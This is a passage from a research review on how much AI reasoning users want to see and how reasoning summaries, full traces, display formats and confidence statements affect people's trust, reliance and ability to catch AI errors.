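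The next question asked which system people would prefer for each of 16 uses. A statistically clear majority preferred the Human-Reasoning AI for five of them, including advising on a moral dilemma, deciding on bail or parole, allocating scarce medical care and choosing military targets. People leaned towards the Machine-Reasoning AI for troubleshooting software and comparing the risk of investments. Predicting the weather and scheduling team meetings were among the uses for which people were least likely to prefer any of the three systems.

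Complexity alone doesn't seem to make people want humanlike reasoning, since fixing software, forecasting the weather and scheduling a team can all be complex. High stakes may not be enough either, because a bad investment can be ruinous. The uses for which a clear majority want humanlike reasoning mostly involve a moral judgement about what should happen to someone.

Keswani and colleagues also compared high and low stakes. They asked people to think of at least two situations of each kind and rate, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would increase their trust in an AI in those situations. A clear explanation that people could see before using the AI scored 0.80 points higher for high-stakes situations than for low-stakes ones (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.05), the largest difference among the five. The difference was 0.65 points for high accuracy and 0.37 points for making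 decisions as the user would.

The words that came up most often were "movie" and "restaurant" for low stakes and "medical" for high stakes. Many people were therefore comparing something like choosing a film with making a medical decision, which usually differ in complexity and how easy they are to check, as well as in stakes.

### Tasks with three steps and six steps

One experiment, *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), did vary the number of steps in a request. Its 45 participants, all from one automotive company, sat in a mock-up of a car and gave spoken requests to an assistant. The three-step request was to find the fastest route to work and add a stop at a McDonald's. The six-step request was to find a contact, look up his address in an email, plan the route, check the battery and add a charging stop if necessary. The assistant either stayed silent until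 it had finished or reported its planned steps and results along the way. Each person tried both versions with both kinds of request, sometimes while keeping a simulated car in its lane.

People preferred the updates on every measure. They rated the assistant as faster, had a better experience and found the tasks slightly less frustrating. Trust also rose, though the increase was small and uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.60 points on a seven-point scale).

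According to the abstract, these benefits hold across levels of task complexity, but Kirmayr and colleagues measured only perceived speed separately for simple and complex requests. The table gives the average speed ratings, from 1 (very slow) to 7 (very fast).

| Request | Silent until finished | Updates along the way | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps, 26 seconds | 4.10 | 5.19 | 1.09 |
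| Six steps, 45 seconds | 3.62 | 4.97 | 1.35 |

The updates helped a little more with the longer request. This may be because people waited 19 seconds longer, and a silent wait is tedious however complex the task is. The study doesn't show whether the six-step request made people more eager to know what the assistant was doing, because they rated their experience and trust only after doing both kinds of request.

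In interviews afterwards, participants talked more about what could go wrong than about the number of steps. They wanted the assistant to check with them before contacting someone, and one said that a lot can go wrong with emails. For a fast-food stop, many wanted the assistant to go ahead with little discussion. "McDonald's, just take the faster one," said one participant. Sending an email is a short task, so these preferences seem to depend more on the stakes than on complexity.

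None of the studies described here randomly assigned people to simple or complex requests, kept the stakes the same and asked how much reasoning they expected to see. A study that did so could use four requests such as these:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Convert a recipe from cups to millilitres | Convert a drug dose from milligrams to millilitres |
| Complex | Draft an itinerary for a weekend away | Draft a weekly schedule for taking six medicines |

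Each participant would get one request and choose between the answer alone, a summary and the full reasoning trace. If people chose more reasoning for the itinerary than for the recipe, and more for the medicine schedule than for the single dose, that would be good evidence that complexity itself matters. The researchers would also have to ask participants how easy each answer seemed to check, because a schedule for six medicines is harder to check than one conversion. Without such a study, the claim that people expect more reasoning for complex requests is based on comparisons in which several things changed at once.

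### Surprising results and unfamiliar systems

Whether people want an explanation can also change when the request stays the same. *To explain or not?*, a Penn State news release, describes an experiment in which 227 single people signed up to a dating site the researchers had invented. The site told everyone that it normally generated five "Top Picks", then showed each person two, five or ten. Participants could ask for more information about their results before they rated their trust in the system.

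People who got the five matches they were promised trusted the system without an explanation. A simple explanation increased trust among those who got ten, while those who got only two needed a more detailed one. Everyone made the same request, so its complexity cannot account for the difference. The researchers had expected people with ten matches to be content, but this group was curious too.

This only partly agrees with Kizilcec's study of essay grades, where some explanation maintained disappointed learners' trust but more detail undid the benefit. Disappointed people may therefore want more information without finding all of it reassuring. The dating experiment also shows only what raised trust, not whether the extra trust was deserved, because the researchers decided how many matches each person saw and so there was no real success rate to compare it with.

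Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, surveyed 33 students and academics about a household robot that does something unexpected in a kitchen. In one example of such behavior, the user asks the robot to put the used cups into the dishwasher, but the robot goes to the dishwasher first and leaves the cups on the table. Participants read each scenario, rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

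Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). For a person who is equally likely to want one or not, one extra point raises the probability from 50% to 77%, and two points raise it to 92%. All the scenarios involved an action the researchers expected people to find odd, so the survey provides little evidence about routine behaviour.

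Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation, again from 1 to 5. They gave the highest average, 4.38, to an explanation that named the circumstances behind the robot's decision. When Wang and colleagues added a further action that the user didn't need to know about, the score fell to 4.06. Long accounts of what the robot believed and intended scored 3.88 and 3.34. Explanations that mentioned only the action or the overall goal scored lowest, at 1.53 and 1.59. People who were surprised evidently wanted the reason for the surprise more than a full account of the robot's state. Similarly, an assistant that rejects the cheapest hotel could say in one sentence that the hotel is an hour from the centre.

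Familiarity reduces the amount of detail people want. Many of the people Kirmayr and colleagues interviewed wanted the car assistant to report in detail at first and say less once it had proved reliable. One participant thought even complex tasks could get shorter reports if they came up regularly. By this standard, the right amount of detail for the six-step request depends on how often the user has made it. Participants still wanted the assistant to ask what they meant when a request was ambiguous, however much they trusted it. They also wanted to hear about anything new.

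These were predictions, since each participant spent only about an hour with the assistant. Showing less detail also carries a risk. Participants implied that they would want the detail back if their trust was shaken, but people who read less have fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong.

### How involved people want to be

People also differ in how involved they want to be in the reasoning. One participant in the study by Pang and colleagues had always wanted to edit a model's reasoning. Another, a film producer, wanted only a few general recommendations when facing a hard decision and found the process "too logical". The producer also said that if the model had to confirm things so many times, it was probably not very good. Some other participants wanted the model to ask for confirmation more often.

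Two participants later tried Hippo on complex questions from their own work, and they disagreed too. A neuroscientist asking how the brain consolidates memories felt that he had the answer halfway through and wanted to skip to the end. A financial analyst was considering the purchase of a company and, unlike the neuroscientist, would have to defend a decision. He wanted to go through the logic carefully and said that a bare list of pros and cons would immediately make him ask for the reasons.

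The average ratings in the main study, on a seven-point scale, show where the tree made a difference.

| Statement rated | Ordinary editable trace | Hippo | Statistically reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could easily control the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | Yes |
| I was aware of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | Yes |
| I feel confident about my potential decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | Yes |
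| I am satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | No |
| I was fairly cautious when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | No |
| I could see myself using this for high-stakes decisions | 4.00 | 5.25 | No |

Seven people felt more cautious about the final answer after working with the tree, seven felt less cautious and two felt no different. One person who felt less cautious said they had spent more time on the reasoning and trusted the answer to reflect their feedback. That trust may be reasonable for a dilemma about a friend, where a good answer depends on the user's own values. It would be riskier for a factual question, because a model can follow the user's feedback and still get the facts wrong. The study could not test this because neither dilemma had a correct answer.

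People in the car study disagreed about interruptions. When they were listening to music or had a passenger, some wanted a single summary at the end, while others still wanted spoken updates. Participants broadly supported a way to mute the assistant. One preferred updates in small pieces because the same information was harder to absorb all at once. If people differ this much over the same request, a company that decides how much reasoning to show based on complexity alone will annoy some users. A panel that opens on request would suit more of them, provided they open it when they need it.

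### What people say and what they do

Interviewers can create some of the demand they measure. When Juneja and colleagues first asked how search engines could improve, participants wanted page previews, longer descriptions, publication dates and the logos of websites they knew. Nobody mentioned explanations until the interviewer had defined the term and shown examples, and two of the 12 participants never really understood the idea. Juneja and colleagues concluded that people may not naturally look for explanations when they search.

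Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people at a London university use Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a web browser. Participants first looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient, then planned a city visit with transport, a museum and a restaurant. The second task involved more steps and choices, but nobody asked Copilot in either task how it had produced its answers.

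Participants may have been interested in the reasoning without realizing they could ask for it. But their use of sources suggests that they were easily satisfied. They knew that AI could invent facts and said they would check anything with real consequences, but in practice the presence of links was often enough to reassure them. One person who asked about the drawbacks of thyme was ready to trust a link because it seemed to come from the National Health Service. The page had "Sage and Thyme" in its web address but was about a training course for talking to people in distress. The participant noticed this only after the interviewer asked what the website was about.

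There is a similar gap for reasoning traces. Of the 16 people who tried Hippo, nine said they usually read a model's reasoning in at most three out of ten cases, and two said they never read it. Yet most of the 16 said they would want to double-check the reasoning if they asked for advice on a real problem of their own. Both statements could be true if they seldom ask for serious advice. They may also have been describing how careful they would like to be.

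Preferences can also change when people see a real display. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred a confidence percentage to a label such as "high confidence" because it seemed more exact. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw one chatbot answer about caring for a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Before learning whether the answer was right, people who saw a percentage trusted the chatbot least and those who saw a label trusted it most, which nothing in the interviews had suggested. The difference was small, and lower trust is not a fault if the answer is wrong.

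People in the experiment also rated incorrect answers almost as accurate as correct ones, with averages of 3.63 and 3.78 on a five-point scale. The incorrect answer about the drug recommended five times the correct starting dose. The incorrect physics answer included working that multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing it. People were more sceptical of medical answers than of the others whichever display they saw, so they did pay attention to the stakes. But scepticism about a whole subject lowers trust in its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

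Stated wishes are also weak evidence because people who tell an interviewer that they want full transparency give up neither money nor reading time. In the maze experiments, people had to give up some of their pay to see an explanation, so they had a reason to decide how much they wanted it. Choices between real examples, such as the votes on six reasoning formats that Lim, Shin and Hong collected, are somewhat better evidence than stated wishes, as are the preferences that an agent can learn from a user's behaviour over time.

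People can want the same explanation for opposite reasons. In the survey by Keswani and colleagues, one respondent wanted to see humanlike reasoning about a health question because it would make them more likely to accept the AI's decision. Another wanted to know how the AI had reached a diagnosis so that they could correct a wrong assumption. Seeing the reasoning might lead the first person to accept more wrong answers and the second to accept fewer, so we can't predict its effect from a survey that counts them both as wanting an explanation.

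## Experiments that vary how much reasoning is shown

Two large experiments tested whether people make better decisions after reading an AI's reasoning, by showing them no reasoning, a short version or a longer one. People who saw reasoning trusted the AI more or followed it more often, and a short text had about as much effect as a longer one. But the reasoning didn't make them better at judging when the AI was right.

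### Screening job candidates

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), Chen, Gao and Liang asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each job candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave the most weight to personality fit determined whether hiring the candidate was the right decision.

Participants learned the pattern from ten past decisions. They then judged 20 candidates knowing only education and experience, and another 20 knowing the personality score as well. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same ten past decisions but never saw a personality score, and the researchers told participants this before they judged the second 20. The missing score mattered because two of the ten past candidates both had a 3 for education and a 2 for experience, but the company had hired only one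 of them.

Chen, Gao and Liang chose the formula so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first phase and less accurate in the second. A sensible participant would therefore follow the AI often at first and overrule it more often later. For every candidate, participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but didn't learn which ones were correct.

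One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, followed by its recommendation. A second group also saw brief reasoning, and a third saw what the researchers call extensive reasoning. In the example they give, the brief version takes about 60 words to compare the candidate with a better-educated one whom the company had rejected. The extensive version adds two more arguments for the same decision and is about 180 words long.

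Both versions, even the extensive one, are summaries rather than full reasoning traces. The researchers considered Gemini's original reasoning too long to read, so they had a model rewrite it as three reasons supporting the decision. The instructions left little room to include any doubts from the original.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, first phase | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
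| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, second phase | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy from first to second phase (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Showing either brief or extensive reasoning made participants agree with the AI more than showing none. The differences were statistically significant except for brief reasoning in the first phase, which narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.053). Agreement didn't differ reliably between brief and extensive reasoning.

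Chen, Gao and Liang call agreement "trust", but it is closer to reliance. Even as a measure of reliance, agreement is too high, because it includes cases in which the participant had already reached the same decision alone.

People in all three groups followed the AI less in the second phase, when they knew the most important fact and it didn't, but the reasoning weakened this adjustment. Without reasoning, people disagreed with the AI on 11.3% of candidates in the first phase, when both had the same information, and on 22.7% in the second. Extensive reasoning reduced disagreement by a similar proportion in both phases, about 18% in the first and 19% in the second.

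Users of real assistants are often in the same position as these participants in the second phase. A traveller may know that a friend in Vienna is free only on Saturday, while the assistant has three good reasons for a Sunday visit. The reasons may all be true, but they leave out the friend's plans.

### A smaller gain from a higher starting point

The smaller rise in accuracy doesn't by itself prove that reasoning made people's decisions worse. The rise is second-phase accuracy minus first-phase accuracy, so it also shrinks if people do better in the first phase. Chen, Gao and Liang do report modest accuracy gains from reasoning in the first phase, when people and the AI had the same information. If brief reasoning had raised first-phase accuracy by 2 points, people who saw it would have been exactly as accurate in the second phase as those who saw no reasoning.

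The agreement rates suggest that the higher starting point isn't the whole explanation. In the first phase, people who saw extensive reasoning agreed with the AI on 20 more candidates in every 1,000 than people who saw none. Even if the AI was right about all 20, they would have been only 2 points more accurate. Their later gain was 3.2 points smaller, so in the second phase they would have been at least 1.2 points less accurate than people who saw no reasoning. For brief reasoning, the same calculation gives a gap of at least 0.7 points.

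This assumes that the reasoning didn't also help people reject wrong recommendations in the first phase. Differences of this size could also be partly due to chance. Most likely, the reasoning helped a little when the AI had as much information as the person and did a little harm when it had less.

Participants had to decide alone before seeing the AI's answer, and could earn money for deciding correctly. This rules out one common explanation for overreliance, that people never think about the problem because the AI's answer is already on the screen. But the design doesn't fully separate the amount of text from the time it took to appear. The words appeared at 20 per second, and the researchers made the wait the same for the version without reasoning and the brief version, so people with the extensive version waited several seconds longer.

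### Ten logic problems

In the second experiment, from *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logical reasoning problems like those in the LSAT, the law school admission test that Bansal and colleagues had used. One problem asked which of five statements most resembled Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. Each problem had an AI chat window beside it, and participants had to consult the AI at least once before answering.

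One group received only the AI's answers, a second received a reasoning summary with each answer, and a third received the full reasoning trace. The researchers chose problems on which the AI scored 5 out of 10, so anyone who copied all its answers would also score 5.

After the last problem, participants estimated how many they had solved. Overestimation is this estimate minus the real score. Participants also filled in a trust questionnaire and rated how pleasant the assistant was to use, meaning how interesting, exciting and novel it was. Fernandes and colleagues call this "hedonic appeal".

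| Average result | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Pleasantness, from −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The cleanest comparison is between the answer alone and the summary, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw its answer without having to ask for it separately. The summary made people trust the AI more and enjoy using it more, but it didn't help them solve more problems. Their overestimation was slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

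The summary group also took longer, averaging 59 minutes compared with 43 for the answer-only group. Reading accounts for only part of the difference, because only the summary group had to answer questions about the reasoning. The two groups reported about the same mental workload.

These results surprised the researchers, who had predicted that any reasoning would improve scores and that summaries would give people the most accurate picture of their own performance. The only prediction that was partly supported was that reasoning would raise trust and confidence. It raised trust but not confidence.

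Full traces looked worse in preliminary results from the same project. Fernandes, Kosch and colleagues (2026), in a workshop paper with the same main title, reported an average overestimation of 2.37 for summaries and 3.16 for full traces. The later analysis probably has lower figures because it excludes people who gave impossible answers, such as claiming to have solved more than ten problems.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

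People who overestimate their total score may still know which of their answers are likely to be wrong. To check this, Fernandes and colleagues had participants rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

One way to analyse the ratings is to compare a person's confidence in one of their right answers and one of their wrong answers, both picked at random. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the right answer would have the higher rating half the time. It had the higher rating 58.6% of the time in the answer-only group, 58.7% with summaries and 56.2% with full traces. People were only slightly better than chance at telling which of their answers were right, and seeing the reasoning didn't improve this.

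Average confidence ratings also exceeded accuracy, by 18.9 percentage points with the answer alone, 22.2 with the summary and 26.5 with the full trace. Only the difference between the full trace and the answer alone was statistically reliable.

The Brier score combines both kinds of error. For each answer, it takes the confidence as a number from 0 to 1, subtracts 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, and squares the result:

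Brier score = average of (confidence − correctness)².

Someone who is 90% confident scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower scores are better. The average scores were 0.289 for the answer alone, 0.296 for the summary and 0.342 for the full trace. A person who left the slider at 50 for every problem would have scored 0.25, which is better than all three averages.

The type of task may affect calibration more than the explanation does. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people's confidence matched their accuracy better when they worked with census data than with data about students. It found no evidence that the kind of explanation made a substantial difference.

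### Whether pleasantness leads people to overestimate themselves

Fernandes and colleagues also tried to explain why people who saw reasoning might overestimate their scores. One possibility is that they trusted the AI more and so assumed their answers were right. Another is that the conversation felt smooth and interesting, and they took this as a sign that they were doing well.

The researchers compared the two explanations using a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a display into separate paths. They measured the effects in standard deviations, which describe how much people differ from one another.

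1. Compared with the answer alone, both kinds of reasoning raised pleasantness by 0.45 standard deviations. They raised trust by 0.26 (full trace) and 0.30 (summary).
2. Among people with the same display and the same level of trust, one standard deviation more pleasantness went with 0.15 more overestimation. The figure for trust, with pleasantness held constant, was 0.09, which could be chance.
3. Multiplying the two steps for pleasantness gives 0.45 × 0.15, or about 0.07 standard deviations.

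In this analysis, only pleasantness reliably mediated the effect of seeing reasoning on overestimating one's score. The mediated effect was tiny, about 0.14 of a problem out of ten.

The analysis is also weaker evidence than the comparison between groups. The researchers randomly assigned the displays, but not how pleasant people found them. People may have rated the assistant more highly because they believed they had done well, which would reverse the direction of the effect. Trust and pleasantness were also so closely correlated (0.65) that they are hard to separate, and the indirect effect through trust was reliable when the researchers tested it without pleasantness. A better test would give people the same reasoning at the same length, in either dull or engaging prose.

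### Why the full-trace result is less certain

People who saw the full trace solved 0.72 fewer problems than people who saw only the answer. The trace may not have caused this difference, because the two groups differed in other ways.

GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so the full-trace group used a different OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, which does. Both models scored 5 on the ten problems, but their wording and their replies to follow-up questions may have differed. The full-trace group also had to press a button after reading the trace to see the AI's final answer, while the other groups saw the answer straight away. Fernandes and colleagues wanted the button to make people form their own opinion first. They argue that this should have helped, so the harm from the trace may be even greater than it appears. That is possible, but the experiment didn't test the button separately.

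Participants' own descriptions suggest how a long trace could do harm. In the full-trace group, 35% said they used the AI mainly as a source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out an answer themselves and compared it with the AI's reasoning. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden. One participant called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the AI to "dumb it down" and shorten its reasoning.

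*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), a smaller experiment, avoided the problem of different models by taking all its answers and traces from DeepSeek R1. A second model wrote the summaries. The questions came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow some of the science but would struggle to solve the questions themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and 25 people saw each display.

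| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60.4% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 51.0% | 54.0% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with the full trace, 56.2% with the summary and 53.8% with the answer alone. The figures for the full trace don't quite support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces lead people to accept more answers whether the answers are right or wrong.

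With so few people, the 6.6-point difference between the full trace and the answer alone has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so the experiment is poor evidence that full traces help. But it is a reason to doubt that the trace alone lowered scores in the LSAT experiment, since people who saw the same model's answers with and without a trace showed no sign of such harm.

### Short and long reasoning

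In both large experiments, most of the effect on trust or reliance came from showing some reasoning at all. In the second phase of the hiring task, people agreed with the AI 81.3% of the time when it showed about 60 words of reasoning and 81.7% when it showed about three times as many. In the LSAT task, average trust was 3.83 with the summary and 3.80 with the full trace. The results were similar even though the hiring task measured behaviour and the LSAT task measured attitude.

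*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, an earlier paper by Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, found a different result for length. Each increase in the length of an explanation made people more confident in the AI's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 179 participants saw explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, one of the models tested, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. The shortest version, with nine words, gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence. Participants rated a right answer higher than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the shortest version, where guessing would give 50%.

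The disagreement may have arisen because each of these participants saw all three lengths, on different questions, so a long explanation could stand out as more thorough. In the two larger experiments, each person saw only one length and had nothing to compare it with. The older models may also have made a difference.

If comparison is the reason, the effect matters for assistants that adjust how much reasoning they show to suit the request. Their users would see one line for a unit conversion and several paragraphs for planning a trip to Vienna. Some might take the longer text as a sign of a more reliable answer, although the assistant is more likely to make a mistake on the trip. No one has tested this directly, but the results for different lengths make it a plausible risk.

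### What follows for simple and complex requests

Neither of the large experiments compared simple requests with complex ones. The hiring task involved two or three scores. The ten LSAT problems required more thought, but they were all of the same general kind. Comparing the two experiments wouldn't show the effect of complexity either, because they used different models, displays and measures. Chen, Gao and Liang name task complexity as a topic for later research.

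The LSAT problems were demanding, and a summary of the AI's reasoning didn't help. This counts against one argument for showing more reasoning on complex requests, which is that people do better on a demanding problem if they can see how the AI tackled it. However, the experiment can't show whether reasoning is more useful for complex requests than for simple ones, because nobody received a simple problem. A summary might be just as useless for a unit conversion, or it might do more harm there.

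The AI's answers in these tasks were also hard to check. A participant could compare the AI's reasoning about a job candidate with the ten past cases, but not with the personality score that the AI lacked. In the LSAT task, checking an argument took much the same skill as solving the problem. Fernandes and colleagues suggest an experiment in which people can check some answers with one click, for example with a calculator or a search, but not others.

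They also present their result as evidence against the cost-benefit account, because they think it predicts that explanations requiring more effort will reduce overreliance. But the maze experiments support the opposite prediction, that explanations help when they make checking easier. A long trace that is hard to check should therefore help little.

Palod and colleagues came closest to comparing easy and hard requests. Before participants saw each AI answer, they said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows how often they then judged the AI's answer correctly.

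| Participant's view of the problem | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the solution immediately | 80.0% | 79.2% | 63.6% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 51.8% | 61.7% |
| Couldn't solve it | 46.7% | 57.0% | 58.9% |

People who couldn't solve a problem straight away judged more answers correctly when they saw reasoning. Those who thought they knew the solution did no better with a summary, and worse with the full trace. This hints only weakly that reasoning is more useful for harder requests. The researchers had chosen participants who were unlikely to know the solutions, so few judgements came from people who thought they did. Those people also had to write down their own answer before they saw the AI's, which the others did not.

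The table sorts problems by how hard they were for the person judging them, rather than by how many steps they involve. A physics problem may be routine for an engineer and impossible for a lawyer. If the pattern holds in a larger experiment, an assistant would need to know something about the user as well as the request to decide how much reasoning to show.

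## Experiments that vary the form of the reasoning and plant errors in it

Researchers have compared the same reasoning presented as plain steps, as a plan followed by a solution, and as arguments for and against the answer, often after planting a known mistake in the text. People located a mistake more easily in plain steps than in a plan followed by a solution, and those who read arguments on both sides accepted slightly fewer wrong answers. The form people liked best did not always help them most. Most of the experiments are small, and explanations that helped a great deal with logic questions did not help with visual puzzles.

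### Six ways to write out one solution

Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats. The table shows roughly what a reader would see for an invented question about the cost of three nights at a hotel that charges €80 a night plus a €10 cleaning fee.

| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | "€250." |
| Plain steps | "Three nights cost 3 × €80 = €240. With the fee, the total is €250." |
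| Repeated attempts | Separate solutions, with a note of how many reached €250 |
| Plan, then solution | "Plan: find the price of the nights, then add the fee. Solution: 3 × €80 = €240, and €240 + €10 = €250." |
| Sub-questions | "What do the nights cost? €240. What is the total with the fee? €250." |
| Template | "Total = rate × quantity + fixed fee. Here, €80 × 3 + €10 = €250." |

The problems covered arithmetic, factual questions and logic. The researchers kept only the 27, out of 140, that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format. They then inserted a wrong calculation or a false premise into one step of some of the solutions.

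The participants were fifty students from courses that one of the researchers taught. In the error task, each student read one problem in all six formats. Some versions were correct and some were flawed, and the student said which step was wrong, if any. At the end, the students chose the format they had found most helpful overall for judging AI output.

| Format | False alarms on correct reasoning | Found the right step, among those who picked one | Votes for most helpful |
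|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
| Sub-questions | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
| Repeated attempts | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 |
| Plan, then solution | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
| Template | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 |

Five students saw no difference between the formats. The counts for repeated attempts are larger because students judged several attempts separately. A false alarm here includes the reply "I cannot determine".

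The format made almost no difference to whether students suspected an error, which they did in at least 92% of the flawed solutions in every format, but it affected whether they could locate the error. Among all students who read a flawed version, 21 of 24 found the faulty step in plain steps, but only 12 of 24 found it in a planned solution.

One possible reason is that a solution with a plan presents the same steps twice, first in the plan and then in the working. If the plan is to pay for four nights and the solution then multiplies €80 by four, a reader may see that the total is wrong but think the error is in the multiplication instead of the plan. Lim and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

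They also report no significance tests. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.42 for the difference in false alarms between plain steps and planned solutions, so that difference could easily be chance. It gives p = 0.004 for the difference in locating errors, which is much stronger evidence. However, each of those two percentages is based on only six flawed texts, and the mistakes in the planned versions may have been harder to locate.

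The design probably contributed to the high detection rates. A student who had just read that three nights cost €240 would easily notice another version in which they cost €270. Users of a real assistant normally see only one version, so they have nothing to compare it with.

Lim and colleagues describe their tasks as varying in complexity, but solutions averaged only 3.3 steps for the factual questions and 4.2 for arithmetic, which is short enough to follow without a plan. In a trace of several pages, a plan at the top might help readers find the part they want to check, so plain steps may lose their advantage on longer problems.

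### Mistakes that leave nothing to point at

Some kinds of mistake are harder to find than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation, with a model's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning was either intact or contained one of three kinds of error. The examples in the table are invented, based on the weekend in Vienna.

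| Reasoning | Example | People who reported an error |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | | 15.5% |
| Missing step | The assistant doesn't mention that the hotel is an hour from the centre | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | It mentions the hour's journey, then praises the central location | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | It promises a free breakfast that the hotel doesn't offer | 66.3% |

Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but they have to think of a missing step themselves. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some people may also have considered the missing step too obvious to mention. The six AI models that the researchers asked to check the texts had the same difficulty. They detected 30% to 68% of missing steps and 70% to 94% of contradictions, depending on the model.

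Missing steps were also the most common fault in reasoning that the researchers had not altered. They used GPT-5.2 to label explanations from the same six models, and it found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations. Two people checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 92% of them.

These results are a reason to be cautious about reasoning summaries, which have to leave steps out. A traveller who reads a summary is unlikely to notice that it omits the misread date.

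Errors in the reasoning lowered trust in the model mainly among people who spotted them. Those who reported the error gave an average trust rating of 1.99 out of 7, while those who missed it gave 3.12, almost as high as the 3.23 from people who saw intact reasoning. Ordinary users would probably spot fewer errors, because Park and colleagues asked every participant directly whether the reasoning contained one.

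The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "definitely" or "possibly". People reported an error 40.5% of the time when the tone was confident, 47.0% when it was neutral and 50.4% when it was hesitant, but their trust hardly changed. These percentages are close to the average across all four kinds of reasoning, including intact reasoning, so part of the drop in reported errors when the tone was confident may reflect fewer false alarms. Even so, the effect appeared strongest for missing steps, where readers already did worst.

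### Reasoning behind a button

A button that opens the reasoning seems a sensible compromise if people differ in how much they want to read. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 68 people, using short factual questions such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. One group saw the reasoning together with the answer, another saw it after a short delay, and a third had to press a button to see it.

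Each person saw six answers, three of which had flawed reasoning. The reasoning ended with a statement of certainty, a statement of hesitation or neither.

| What the researchers varied | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| When the reasoning appeared | 89% at once, 95% after a delay, 88% on request |
| Whether it contained a flaw | 94% without a flaw, 86% with one |
| How certain it sounded | 96% certain, 91% no statement, 84% hesitant |

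The timing made no statistically significant difference to acceptance, trust or confidence, but groups of 22 or 23 people are too small to rule out a modest effect. Sun and colleagues don't report how often people pressed the button. If nearly everyone did, the third group had much the same experience as the first, but if few did, the result would suggest that people can do without the reasoning on a simple factual question.

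The drop from 94% to 86% shows that readers noticed bad reasoning, but not that they became better at rejecting wrong answers. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the assistant correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, but its flawed reasoning begins by placing the city in California. Someone who rejects the answer because of that sentence has found a real mistake but made the wrong decision. Several participants described this kind of mismatch between answer and reasoning as confusing, and one said it made them "more wary".

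The statement at the end shifted acceptance by 12 percentage points, compared with 8 points for the flaw, even though the statement was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound. An assistant can easily write a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", and a user who relies on it will accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

Signals of certainty can still be useful if they match how often the AI is right. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* describes an experiment in which 184 people solved logic puzzles, and well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%.

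When Sun and colleagues asked which features of the reasoning had helped, participants mentioned separate steps that let them see where an answer was going wrong. Some wanted a summary first and the full version afterwards. The experiment did not test that arrangement because it offered only a button that showed or hid all of the reasoning.

### Arguments for and against the answer

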